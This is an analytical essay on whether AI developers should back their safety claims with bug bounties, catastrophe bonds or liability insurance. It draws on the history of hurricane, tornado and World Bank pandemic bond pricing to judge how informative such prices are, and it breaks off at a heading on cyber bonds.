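# Should AI developers fund bounties, bonds or insurance priced on their own models' failure?

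## What a price on a model's failure would have to show

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, regularly make claims about their models' safety. Independent evaluators check some of these claims, but customers, regulators and the public have to take the developer's word for much of the rest.

One suggestion is that developers attach money to their claims about their models. A developer could pay people who manage to break its model, sponsor a bond whose investors lose their money if the model causes a catastrophe, or buy insurance against the damage. Each arrangement produces a price (a reward, a rate of return or a premium) that somebody agreed to with their own money at stake. An outsider may be able to infer something about the risk from that price, and this inference is called a price signal.

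People have long priced rare disasters such as hurricanes and reactor accidents, so there is a record to learn from. Knowing who pays whom helps in understanding that record.

### Following the money

A bug bounty is a reward that a company offers to outsiders for finding and reporting a defined kind of flaw. The developer pays when someone finds such a flaw, ideally before it causes any harm. A developer with a weak model pays out rewards, and people who search and find nothing get nothing for their time. Someone the model harms a year later gets no money from the bounty.

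A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors lose some or all of the money they put in if a defined disaster happens. Insurers developed these bonds after Hurricane Andrew, which caused $15.5 billion of insured damage in 1992 and caused eight insurance companies to fail. The sponsor pays the investors for bearing the risk and receives the money they lose if the disaster happens. The trigger is the test in the contract that decides whether the bond pays out.

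The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) follows one such bond from its sale until investors lost all their money. In November 2010 the insurer American Family Mutual wanted protection against thunderstorms and tornadoes. Investors put $100 million into a company created only for this deal, and the company kept the cash in a fund of US Treasury securities. Investors received the fund's interest plus $6.25 million a year from American Family. If the insurance industry's total losses from such storms passed $825 million, American Family would get a dollar for each dollar above that, up to the full $100 million.

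Tornadoes then struck in spring 2011. By the end of October, AIR Worldwide, the independent modeling firm responsible for the estimate, put the industry's losses at $836.6 million, so the investors had lost $11.6 million. Four weeks later, the firm changed its classification of one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". The estimate rose to $954.6 million, and the investors lost their entire investment.

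AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes something like a catastrophe bond in which an AI developer takes the insurer's place and a catastrophe involving its model takes the place of the tornadoes. An ordinary catastrophe bond pays its sponsor, which here would be the developer. People harmed by the model would receive the payout only if the contract, a statute or a court directed it to them.

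With liability insurance, the developer pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays successful claims against the developer up to the policy's limit. Above that limit, the developer pays until it runs out of money, and any remaining claims go unpaid.

Insurers also worry about accumulation risk, the danger that one event causes claims on many policies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could affect many policyholders at the same time. For the largest losses, the paper suggests an industry mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, like the one American nuclear operators already have.

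### What goes into the number

The expected loss is the probability of a loss times its size. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $1 million a year, or 1% of the money at risk.

Sensible investors would not bear that risk for $1 million a year, because they would only break even on average and would lose their whole investment in a bad year. Suppose they ask for $4 million. The spread is what a catastrophe bond pays investors each year for bearing the risk, on top of the interest earned on the collateral, and here it is 4%. The risk load is the part of the spread above the expected loss, here 3%. Insurance premiums also contain a risk load. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, here 4.

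An outsider usually wants to know the expected loss, but the market price is the spread. To estimate the expected loss, the outsider has to guess the multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss. AI Frontiers, using data from Artemis, a publication that tracks catastrophe bonds, puts past multiples at roughly 2 to 5, and higher for novel or poorly modeled risks. In that range, a 10% spread could mean an expected loss anywhere from 2% to 5% a year, which is a big difference for anyone deciding whether to license a model.

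The multiple of expected loss that investors charge also varies. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, studied bonds issued between 1998 and 2008 and found that spreads rose linearly with expected loss, with a different line for each type of disaster. The rarest events therefore had the highest multiples. They conjecture that part of the spread compensates investors for uncertainty about the expected loss estimate. Investors who own AI shares may also want a higher spread on an AI bond because, as AI Frontiers points out, a disaster bad enough to trigger the bond would probably hit those shares on the same day.

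So a spread might be high because the model is dangerous, because investors do not understand the model, or because the bond fits poorly with their other investments. The outsider was hoping to learn only about the danger.

### Three jobs for the same money

Advocates of bonds and insurance for AI tend to credit them with several benefits at once, including informing outsiders about the risk, giving the developer a reason to take care, and compensating victims. These three are worth separating because an arrangement can do one well and another badly. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) partly make this distinction in *AI Governance through Markets*, where they assign spreading risk to insurance and discovering information to auditing.

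Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the US government's schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates. Such a scheme may have plenty of money to compensate victims, but its rate doesn't show which reactor is riskier.

Premiums can also encourage the right amount of care while being a poor measure of risk. A company's incentive to take a precaution depends mainly on how much its premium falls when it does, and much less on the overall level of the premium. If an insurer charged every developer $5 million too little but still took the right amount off for each safeguard, the developers would have the right incentive, but anyone reading the premiums would think the whole industry safer than it is. Trout makes the underlying point in a footnote about firms whose premiums change by the right amount with the care they take but are set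 at the wrong level.

Compensation can also create moral hazard, where people take less care because others will pay for their losses. Insurers try to limit it by making clients bear part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. Scholars have long disagreed about how often these measures outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer, thinks they can for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

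He is optimistic partly because liability alone is a weak deterrent. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it could cause, so the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. A developer with $50 billion in assets and a model capable of causing $1 trillion in damage can lose at most $50 billion in court. Insurance could improve on this, since a premium that tracks the risk makes the developer pay for the expected loss a little each year, before anything happens. But a judgment-proof company has no selfish reason to buy cover for damages it would never pay, which is why Trout wants the law to require it.

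Bankruptcy costs the owners their future profits as well as their present assets, so a firm that expects to earn a great deal may be very careful. A firm that mainly fears running out of money in the ordinary course of business, however, has reason to spend less on safety.

Judgment-proofness also limits the information prices provide, because if developers buy cover only for the losses they could actually suffer, the market doesn't price the rest.

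### Five tests of a credible price

Five conditions seem necessary for an outsider to be justified in relying on one of these prices, and weakness on any of them is a reason to give the price less weight.

Someone independent of the developer must have money at stake. Car insurance is a good precedent. American auto insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and Trout considers insurers more credible than carmakers because they are third parties who gain from getting safety right. He adds that such cooperation between insurers is unusual. A captive insurer lacks this independence because it belongs to the company it insures, which in effect pays the premium to itself. An industry mutual falls in between. Its members can lose money through one another's conduct, which gives them good reason to check on each other, but they all want the public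 to think well of the industry.

Bounty hunters pass this test because they are independent and want the money, but unlike investors or insurers, they profit when the model fails rather than when it holds up.

A price on a model's failure requires a definition of the failure and someone who can verify that it happened. This is hard even for weather. If a bond pays according to the sponsor's own losses, the payout matches the damage, but Braun and Kousky (2021) warn in *Catastrophe Bonds* that an insurer with that protection may become careless about which policies it writes and which claims it pays. Paying according to a physical measurement avoids this problem. After Hurricane Sandy flooded the New York subway, the city's transit authority sponsored a $200 million bond that paid according to the height of the water at selected tidal gauges. Gauge readings are hard to dispute, but they can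 miss the damage. This creates basis risk, the chance that a payout does not match the actual loss.

AI has no obvious gauge of insured losses, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives as the reason that catastrophe bonds for AI have not formed. A service outage, the withdrawal of a model or a published account of an incident may bear little relation to what insured businesses lost.

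The party with money at stake must have the relevant information or be able to get it. There are few records of the most extreme storms, so bond investors rely on weather models and data on the buildings in a storm's path. By contrast, the people who know most about a newly released AI model's faults generally work for its developer. For this reason, Trout and colleagues, a large group with members from insurers, universities and AI companies, doubt that bonds could do much price discovery on their own. Someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. AI Frontiers is more hopeful and expects that developers would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits before anyone would buy. The disagreement is about how much a developer would reveal to sell its bonds, and whether investors would refuse to buy if it revealed too little.

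When sellers cannot tell careful developers from risky ones, they face adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest parties to buy cover. A careful developer sees that the standard rate is too high for its own risk and leaves. The seller then raises the rate for the riskier companies that stay. The resulting price reflects a shrinking and unrepresentative pool, and would greatly overstate the careful developer's risk.

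The price must be public and vary between developers. A premium that only the insurer and its client know is of no use to anyone else. Outsiders might learn something about AI in general from a single rate for all developers, but not whose model is safer. The source of the variation also matters. AI Frontiers would have each developer pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an index of its safety practices. Outsiders could compare the surcharges, but they would mostly learn the opinion of whoever compiles the index.

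Finally, the payout must cover a meaningful share of the harm. AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers could at first support a pool of up to $500 million. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion, more than 20,000 times as much. After a disaster of that size, victims would get almost nothing from the pool. The cap also means that the price can't reflect how bad the worst cases are, because investors who can lose no more than $500 million lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one.

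### When the developer pays for the test

The developer funds all three instruments, at least in part. This can make its claims about a model more believable, provided the offer would be expensive for a developer whose claims were false. Suppose a developer posts a $1 million reward for breaking its model. If it estimates from its own tests that there is a 2% chance anyone will succeed, the offer costs $20,000 on average. If it estimates a 90% chance, the offer costs $900,000 on average, and the developer would probably not make it.

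The calculation assumes that the developer has set a fair test. A company that pays for a bounty can usually set its scope, decide whether a reported flaw counts, and choose what to publish. A developer that limits the reward to flaws it has already fixed can offer a large sum with little risk of paying it. Sponsors of catastrophe bonds have some of the same control because they typically hire the firm that models the expected loss, though Bodoff and Gan suggest that investors form their own views and price the bonds accordingly.

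The best evidence among these sources of how much damage this can do comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required them to hire and pay private auditors, who reported their emissions to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. An audit's price was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so presumably some auditors never took them.

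The researchers put a random half of the plants into a new system. They assigned each plant's auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to recheck a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report a false pass under the new system. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants in the new system, and those plants then cut their pollution.

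The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show whether the random assignment, the central fee, the rechecks or the bonus for accuracy had the largest effect. Gujarat's factories are also very different from AI laboratories. Still, the auditors' qualifications, the risk of losing their licenses and the existing court-ordered safeguards were not enough while the plant chose and paid its auditor.

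Developers can also choose whether to disclose deals that fall through. AI Frontiers argues that a failed sale would be informative, since investors who refuse a bond at any plausible price presumably think the risk is higher than the developer has let on. This is right, but only if outsiders hear about the refusal. If a developer sounds out a few investors in private, dislikes the price and drops the idea, outsiders never see a price.

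## How investors price hurricane and earthquake bonds

If outsiders can learn about a rare disaster from a price, they should be able to do so with hurricane and earthquake bonds. Investors have bought these since the 1990s, and the whole catastrophe bond market, most of which covers natural disasters, stood at $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to Artemis. The trade press reports the spread on new bonds, and specialist firms estimate how much investors should expect to lose, so we can check how far someone who saw only the spread would have misjudged the expected loss.

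### One bond from start to finish

The insurer USAA lost $620 million to Hurricane Andrew. In 1997 it wanted cover against a hurricane that would cost it more than $1 billion. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999) gives nearly all the figures for the bond that followed.

The sponsor, USAA, bought one year of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from Residential Re, a company that did no other business. Sponsors usually set up such companies, called special purpose vehicles, in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where the regulations suit them. Residential Re agreed to pay 80% of USAA's losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from any one hurricane, or at most $400 million.

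Residential Re raised that $400 million from investors and kept it as collateral, so it already had the money to pay claims. An ordinary reinsurer pays claims out of its general funds, which might run short after a big enough disaster. The collateral also protected the investors. It would still have been there for them if USAA had gone bankrupt for reasons unrelated to hurricanes, so they took on very little risk besides hurricanes.

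Investors received interest at the rate big banks charged one another, plus a spread of 5.76% a year. If no hurricane cost USAA more than $1 billion by June 1998, they would get all their money back. If one cost USAA $1.25 billion, Residential Re would owe it 80% of the extra $250 million, or $200 million, and the investors would lose half their principal. At $1.5 billion they would lose everything. USAA could hold the collateral for six more months after a storm while it counted the claims.

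Bonds today work much the same way but usually last about three years, and many sponsors divide them into slices called tranches. *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk* (Tomunen, 2019) gives an example with three $100 million tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche start losing money when the sponsor's losses pass $200 million, those in the middle one at $300 million, and those in the highest at $400 million. The lowest tranche is the riskiest, so it pays the highest spread.

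### Choosing the trigger

USAA's bond had an indemnity trigger, so it paid according to the sponsor's own losses. This leaves almost no basis risk, but the payout is slow because the sponsor has to settle its claims and auditors have to check them. Sponsors usually keep a share of the losses to guard against the carelessness that Braun and Kousky warn about, and USAA kept 20%.

An industry loss trigger is based on the total losses of all insurers, compiled by a data firm such as Property Claim Services. One company's carelessness hardly affects that total. But a sponsor with many customers in the worst-hit town can lose far more than its usual share, and everyone still has to wait for the total. American Family's tornado bond used this kind of trigger.

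A parametric trigger uses a physical measurement, such as the wind speed at a named weather station or how hard the ground shook. When a magnitude 8.1 earthquake hit the Mexican state of Chiapas in September 2017, a bond paid out $150 million five weeks later, according to the OECD's *Benefits and challenges of developing catastrophe bond markets in Asia*. In exchange for faster payment, the insured party accepts basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match its losses. Physical measurements can also be disputed. After hurricanes struck Mexico in 2014 and 2015, storm chasers produced air pressure readings that differed from those of the US National Hurricane Center, and the dispute delayed payment for three months.

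Some sponsors compromise with a modelled loss trigger. They feed the measurements into a computer model of the insured buildings, and the bond pays according to the model's estimate of the damage.

Most sponsors accept a slower payout to avoid one that doesn't match their losses. In the second quarter of 2026, indemnity triggers accounted for 81% of the money raised, industry loss triggers for 15% and parametric triggers for about 3%, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). This matters for the price signal because an indemnity bond exposes investors to the sponsor's conduct as well as to the disaster itself. Studies disagree on whether investors charge extra for that exposure. In *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016) cite one study that found no significant effect and another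 that found higher premiums on indemnity bonds, and they attribute the conflict to small samples.

### Where the expected loss comes from

Before selling a bond, the sponsor generally hires a firm to model it. Three firms (AIR, EQECAT and RMS) had modelled virtually every catastrophe bond when Tomunen wrote. Their models have four parts:

- a large set of imaginary disasters with a probability for each, which scientists build from past events and from the physics of storms and earthquakes;
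- a list of the insured buildings, with their locations, materials and replacement costs;
- a set of engineering rules that turn, say, a certain wind speed into a percentage of damage to a wooden house;
- the terms of the insurance policies, such as deductibles, which turn damage into insured losses.

The firm then simulates many years. If, for example, USAA's hurricane losses pass $1 billion in 970 of 100,000 simulated years, investors have a 0.97% chance of losing some money each year, which is the figure AIR gave for the USAA bond. AIR put the chance of losing everything at 0.39% a year, and the expected loss at 0.63%. The expected loss lies between the two because some storms would take only part of the investors' money.

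Modellers of hurricanes and earthquakes have long records to work from, unlike modellers of pandemics and cyberattacks. But the worst storms are rare even in a long record, so much depends on the modeller's choices. For example, the value of the property USAA insured rose between 1997 and 1999, as USAA renewed its bonds, which would have raised the expected loss if the model had not changed. AIR's estimate instead fell from 0.63% to 0.44%, because the firm had revised how it simulated storm paths, wind speeds and damage. Froot wondered whether AIR would have made the same revisions if a major hurricane had struck during those years.

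The expected loss is an estimate that can fall by nearly a third in two years even if the coastline has not changed, though this does not make it a bad estimate.

### What investors add to it

USAA's bond paid a spread of 5.76%, which was 9.1 times its expected loss of 0.63%. The remaining 5.13 percentage points were risk load. Investors received about $23 million for bearing a risk with a modeled expected loss of $2.5 million.

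Investors asked for about three times as many notes as were on sale, and within days the yield had dropped from 5.76% to somewhere above 4%. This suggests that the first price was generous because the product was new and few people understood it, not because investors knew something frightening about the 1997 hurricane season. California's earthquake insurance fund had paid a similarly high price in 1996, when it bought cover from a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway at 6.3 times the expected loss. When the deal was announced, Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million more than the general movement of the stock market would explain, so its shareholders evidently thought the price was well above what the risk was worth.

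Investors charged lower multiples of expected loss as the market grew. In *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, Lane and Mahul (2008) studied 247 tranches from 1997 to early 2008 and found that investors charged 2.69 times the expected loss on average, or about 2.3 times after adjusting for swings in the reinsurance market. A straight line, with a flat 3.2% plus roughly 2.1 times the expected loss, fit the same bonds about as well and was similar to the lines that Bodoff and Gan found.

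In Tomunen's sample of 675 bonds, the average spread was 7.3%, about 3.2 times the average expected loss of 2.3%. Braun's *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds* (2016) covered virtually every tranche sold between June 1997 and December 2012. In that sample, expected loss mattered most for the spread and was the only factor that was a direct estimate of the danger. The spread also depended on the territory, the sponsor's identity, the state of the reinsurance market and the spreads on ordinary corporate bonds with similar ratings.

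Expected loss doesn't distinguish a bond with a 1% chance of losing everything from one with a 10% chance of losing a tenth, because it is 1% for both. In 2000, Morton Lane proposed a formula with two separate inputs, the probability of any loss and the average size of the loss when there is one.

The latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, are lower again. The average spread was 6.63%, of which 3.74 points were risk load. The average expected loss was therefore 2.89% and the multiple 2.29. The averages in Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* are not weighted by deal size, so a small deal counts as much as a billion-dollar one.

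### Working backwards from a 6% spread

An outsider who sees a bond with a 6% spread but has no access to the risk model could estimate the expected loss from AI Frontiers' range of multiples, 2 to 5. That would put it between 1.2% a year, equivalent to losing everything once in 83 years, and 3%, or once in 33 years.

The outsider could try to do better by finding out more about the market. The table shows what several reasonable choices would give.

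| How the outsider converts the 6% | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Multiple of 2 | 3.0% |
| Average multiple in Q2 2026 (2.29) | 2.6% |
| Lane and Mahul's average multiple (2.69) | 2.2% |
| Lane and Mahul's straight line | 1.3% |
| Average multiple in Q2 2023 (4.82) | 1.2% |
| Multiple of 5 | 1.2% |
| Lane and Mahul's estimate for a European windstorm bond, average market | 2.0% |
| Lane and Mahul's estimate for a US hurricane bond, average market | 0.9% |

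The average multiple of 2.69 and the straight line come from the same 247 bonds, but their results for this bond differ by almost a percentage point. The date makes a bigger difference, since a 6% spread in spring 2026 went with about twice the modelled risk that it did in spring 2023.

In the last two rows, the hurricane bond pays the same spread as the windstorm bond, though it looks less than half as risky. Investors in this market already own a great deal of American hurricane risk, and another Florida bond would lose money in the same year as the others, so they charge more to hold it. A European storm is unlikely to arrive in the same year as a Florida hurricane, so they accept a lower spread for the same risk.

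Investors don't have to work out a hurricane bond's risk from its spread, because the offer includes the modeller's estimate. Working it out this way matters for risks where no such estimate exists, or where nobody trusts it, and outsiders have only the spread to go on.

### After a costly year

The money behind catastrophe risk comes from reinsurers and specialist funds. When a disaster uses up some of that money, less is left to cover next year's risks, so sponsors have to offer a higher spread even though the next hurricane is no more likely than before. Froot and O'Connell describe this as a supply curve that shifts back when reinsurers take losses.

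Froot and O'Connell also allow for a competing explanation, in which the spread rises because a disaster persuades people that disasters are more likely than they had thought. An outsider would then be right to take the rise as a warning.

Scarce capital explains both the rise in reinsurance prices after Hurricane Andrew and their later fall. Froot used records of more than 4,000 slices of reinsurance cover bought by American insurers from 1970 to 1998. Between 1992 and 1993 the average premium rose by three times the expected loss, and by 1998 prices had fallen to about half their peak. A sensible person might well have raised their estimate of hurricane risk after Andrew, but would have had little reason to lower it so quickly, because a few quiet years are hardly evidence against a storm that was unlikely in any given year.

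Lane and Mahul describe a series of nearly identical bonds from the reinsurer Swiss Re. In July 2003 it sold one with an expected loss of 4.86% at a spread of 15.25%, and in June 2005 it sold the same risk again at 12%. Hurricane Katrina struck that August. In June 2006 Swiss Re sold a bond with an expected loss of 5.04% at a spread of 17.5%, and a year later it sold that one again at 14%. Someone judging the risk by the spreads alone would have thought it fell by a fifth, rose by almost half, and then fell by a fifth again, though the modelled risk hardly changed.

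Prices in the secondary market, where investors sell bonds to one another, followed the same pattern. The average multiple was 3.34 in mid-2006 and 1.68 in early 2008. This comparison is weaker because it uses the expected loss estimated when each bond was first sold, and investors may have revised their view of hurricane risk after Katrina. Gürtler and colleagues found that Katrina raised premiums mainly by raising what investors charged for each point of modelled expected loss. Scarce capital could explain this, or investors could have stopped trusting the models.

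Earthquake bonds help to separate the two, since Katrina did not change the risk of an earthquake. Investors were charging about 4.5 times the expected loss for American earthquake risk in mid-2006, and about 2.2 times by early 2008. The 2006 estimate comes from only 41 tranches and has a wide margin of error. Lane and Mahul suggest the 2006 price was high because Katrina had shown insurers that a catastrophe also brings claims for injured workers, so reinsurers wanted more earthquake cover when capital was already short.

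The most recent cycle has been at least as steep. The average multiple for 2023 was 4.54, which Artemis (2024) calls the highest in more than 20 years. High returns attract investors, whose money then brings returns down. Spreads widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, and *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) reports that this drew in more investors. They were competing hard by the second quarter of 2026, when 60 of the 70 tranches with full price data sold at a spread below the middle of the sellers' initial range.

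Spreads can fall even when estimated risk rises, so they are not a reliable guide to danger. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the average spread on new bonds fell from 7.23% to 6.63%. Over the same period, their average modelled expected loss rose by about a quarter, from 2.30% to 2.89%, calculated by subtracting the risk load that Artemis reports from the spread.

### How much the market adds to the model

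Suppose the outsider has the model's estimate as well. Would the spread then add anything about the danger?

In a perfectly working market the risk load should be close to zero. The worst natural disasters cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the world's financial assets are worth hundreds of trillions, so investors everywhere could each hold a small share of the risk with little effect on their wealth. In practice, specialist funds hold most of the bonds and own little else. Tomunen reasoned that such a fund would charge most for bonds that lose money in the same years as the rest of its portfolio. He measured this overlap using 500,000 years of simulated disasters. For bonds between 2003 and 2018, the overlap explained 71% of the variation in the risk load.

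This result limits how much the price can reveal about investors' own views, because the simulated disasters also come from a catastrophe model. The modeller supplies the expected loss, and most of the differences in the load follow from how the modeller's disasters overlap. Investors' private beliefs about the danger, along with every other influence on the price, can explain only the remaining 29%.

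Investors might charge the load because they think the models understate the danger. Tomunen found that actual losses were very close to the modelled ones, though with large margins of error. If the models had understated losses by enough to explain the whole load, there would have been only a 2.4% chance of losses as low as those that occurred. Underestimation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole load, but it could explain part of it.

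Etzion, Kypraios and Forgues (2019), in *Employing Finance in Pursuit of the Sustainable Development Goals*, are much more critical of the models. They examined all catastrophe bonds issued up to March 2016 and concluded that the models systematically overestimated the risk and predicted losses no better than guesswork. They add that nobody can strictly prove the models wrong, which seems right. The bonds cover rare events, and many cover the same ones, so hundreds of bonds provide far fewer than hundreds of independent tests. Neither study supports the idea that investors saw dangers the modellers had missed. If the models overestimated the risk, investors were paid even more generously than they appeared to be.

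Etzion and colleagues also found that yields depended mainly on the state of the economy, the money available in the insurance industry and investors' demand, and much less on the odds of a payout. This seems to contradict Braun, who found that expected loss mattered most. I suspect both are largely right about different comparisons.

Bonds sold in the same month have different spreads mostly because their modelled expected losses differ, but the spread for the same risk also changes from year to year, mostly as investors have more or less money to put into these bonds.

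The best argument that these prices are informative therefore comes from comparing bonds from about the same time. In the second quarter of 2026, spreads ran from 1.95% on a tranche covering German floods to 26% on a tranche from an American home insurer with an expected loss of 13.09%. Ranking that quarter's bonds by spread would have given a fair idea of which ones were risky, but most of that ranking came from the modellers' estimates.

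Investors sometimes question the modellers' estimates. Lane and Mahul report that investors knew which firms tended to be cautious about which disasters, and wanted estimates they could compare. The firms responded by re-estimating the risk of nearly all outstanding bonds, including those their competitors had modelled. In early 2008, prices followed the original estimates, from the firms the sponsors had hired, slightly more closely than the new ones. This counts somewhat against Bodoff and Gan's suggestion that investors form their own views.

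Economists report moderate success in forecasting disaster losses from bond yields. It is unclear how much of this success comes from investors' own judgment, because the yield already contains the modelled expected loss. It would have some predictive power even if every investor had copied the modeller's number and added a markup. A fairer test would be whether the spread forecasts losses better than the modelled estimate alone.

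Prices also change with the season. At the end of May 2026, the fund manager Plenum Investments expected spreads to widen moderately through July and then narrow once the hurricane season was in full swing, according to Artemis' *Cat bond market yield rises to 9.42% in May* (2026). Such movements follow real changes in risk, since each week without a storm leaves less of the season remaining, but they can be predicted from the date alone.

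An approaching hurricane would be a much better test, because forecasts change by the hour and investors have strong reason to react. But the OECD, which generally regards these prices as reliable signals, cites research showing that investors trade much less in the risky season, even when a lot of new information is arriving, so prices are more likely to be out of date then. Trading is infrequent all year. In 38% of the cases in Tomunen's data, a bond went a whole quarter without a trade, and the only price available was a dealer's quote at which nobody had necessarily bought or sold.

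## Bonds on pandemics and cyberattacks

Severe pandemics come decades apart, and large cyberattacks are recent and keep changing, so there is little history to check estimates of expected loss against. Sponsors have sold bonds on both anyway, and these are probably a better guide than hurricane bonds to how investors would price a risk as new as an AI catastrophe.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

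Ebola spread across West Africa in early 2014, and outside money was slow to arrive. The World Bank responded by creating the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017) reported that the facility should release money much faster in the next crisis.

Investors would provide part of the money, which the World Bank's launch announcement (2017) put at $425 million in total. This included $320 million of bonds and $105 million of derivatives, contracts that pay out on the same disasters without anyone buying a bond. Japan and Germany funded the spread and the payout would go to the world's poorest countries, whereas in a hurricane bond the insurer that pays the spread also collects the payout.

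The Bank sold the bonds in two classes. AIR, which had estimated the losses for American Family's tornado bond, was the only modeller. Its estimates appear in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $225 million | $95 million |
| Diseases | New influenza viruses, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, filoviruses (such as Ebola), Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
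| Modelled chance of any loss in a year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Spread | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The Bank's own documents give slightly lower figures, 6.5% and 11.1% above the rate at which banks lent to one another. The figures presumably differ because investors' money was held by the World Bank, which can borrow at slightly below that rate.

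Both multiples are below the usual range of 2 to 5. One would expect them to be above it, since no one had sold investors the pandemic risk of poor countries before. Riskier bonds tend to have lower multiples, but that explains only part of the gap. Lane and Mahul's linear formula would have given Class B a spread of about 19%.

Demand seems to explain much of the rest. The Bank first sought at least $100 million and suggested a spread of 12.25% to 13% for Class B. Strong orders let it cut the suggested spread twice and increase the deal to more than three times the original target, while AIR's published risk estimate stayed the same. Investors probably liked that pandemic risk is unrelated to Florida hurricanes. Pension funds bought 42% of Class B and specialist catastrophe bond funds only 35%, so much of the money may have come from investors who don't specialize in pricing disasters.

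The Bank described the strong demand as a sign of "a high level of confidence" in the new instrument, which it may have been. But an outsider trying to learn about pandemic risk from Class B's spread would have been misled. Dividing the spread by 2 to 5 gives an expected loss of 2.3% to 5.8% a year, well below the 7.74% that AIR had calculated.

AIR's figures were more informative than the spread, which was a single price for both diseases and so couldn't separate their risks. Class A investors could lose at most 16.67% of their principal to a coronavirus, but all of it to influenza. In AIR's model, when they lost anything, they lost 73% on average (an expected loss of 3.57% divided by a 4.92% chance of loss). For the average to be that high, influenza must have caused at least two thirds of the loss-making events. So in the model, the chance of a coronavirus costing Class A investors money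 was no more than about 1.6% a year, or once in 60 years.

### Ebola without a payout

The Bank needed a trigger that nobody could dispute, so it used figures published by the World Health Organization (WHO). An outbreak had to pass tests for number of deaths, growth rate and spread across borders. A country in the middle of a terrible epidemic could get nothing if the outbreak failed one of them.

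By December 2018 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed enough people to meet the deaths test for a payout of 30% of Class B, or $28.5 million, but the bonds did not pay because the outbreak had not yet crossed a border. In June 2019 the WHO reported that it had reached Uganda. By then almost 1,400 confirmed deaths were enough for a 60% payout, or $57 million. Artemis noted that new cases still had to be growing fast enough, and the bonds never paid out for Ebola.

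The trigger worked as written, but it had very little to do with how badly Congo needed help, which is a severe case of basis risk. An outbreak is also cheapest to stop while it is small and confined to one country, and the trigger's conditions withheld the money until the outbreak had grown and spread to another country.

There is a reasonable case for the Bank. It had designed the bonds for outbreaks that might become pandemics, and it had set up a separate cash fund, with €50 million from Germany, to help contain diseases that might not qualify for the insurance. Clear tests on public data also meant nobody would have to negotiate during an emergency. Looser tests would have raised the expected loss, so Japan and Germany would have had to pay a higher spread for the same cover.

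By this last argument, the spread was also a poor measure of epidemic risk, because a sponsor can make a bond cheaper by making the trigger harder to meet, with no change in the danger. AIR's 7.74% was the expected loss under these tests, and nobody had priced the chance that Ebola would kill a thousand people in central Africa.

### The coronavirus payout

By 26 February 2020 the new coronavirus had killed 2,763 people, all but 48 of them in China. That met the deaths test, but the border test required more than 20 deaths in a second country. Iran reported its 26th death the next day.

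The growth test took longer to meet. AIR measured growth only across countries that borrow from the World Bank, which excluded the wealthy European countries where the virus was spreading fastest but included China, where the outbreak was shrinking. In its first report, in early April, AIR found that growth was not yet positive and that no payout was due. In its second, on 17 April, it found that growth had turned positive on 31 March, 20 days after the WHO had described the outbreak as a pandemic.

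The bonds and derivatives together paid $195.84 million. Class B investors lost everything, $95 million on the bonds and $55 million on the derivatives. Class A investors lost the maximum of 16.67%, $37.5 million on the bonds and $8.34 million on the derivatives. The Bank said in late April that it could start sending out the money as early as the following week.

This was slow for a facility that was meant to be fast. But on 31 March the poorest countries had only about 4,650 confirmed cases, less than 1% of the world total, though the true number was surely higher because testing was scarce in many of them. The money reached them fairly early in their epidemics, even though the disease had been spreading elsewhere for months.

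Resale prices fell more than six weeks before AIR confirmed that the Class B notes were worthless. In the last week of February, buyers were offering about 45 to 55 cents for each dollar of notes, and by 2 March some price lists showed bids as low as 5 cents. This is the best evidence in either market that prices moved as the risk changed. Traders could compare the WHO's daily reports with known thresholds, which was much easier than judging the danger of a virus no one had seen.

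Class A prices make less sense. Some lists showed bids of 75 to 80 cents on the dollar, although the coronavirus could cost these investors at most 16.67 cents. The notes would still repay at least 83 cents, plus interest, unless an influenza pandemic struck as well. Read as an estimate of the likely loss, a 75-cent bid implied a loss of 25 cents, more than the contract allowed for any coronavirus. Frightened sellers and a shortage of buyers are a better explanation for the low bids.

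### Cyber bonds since 2023

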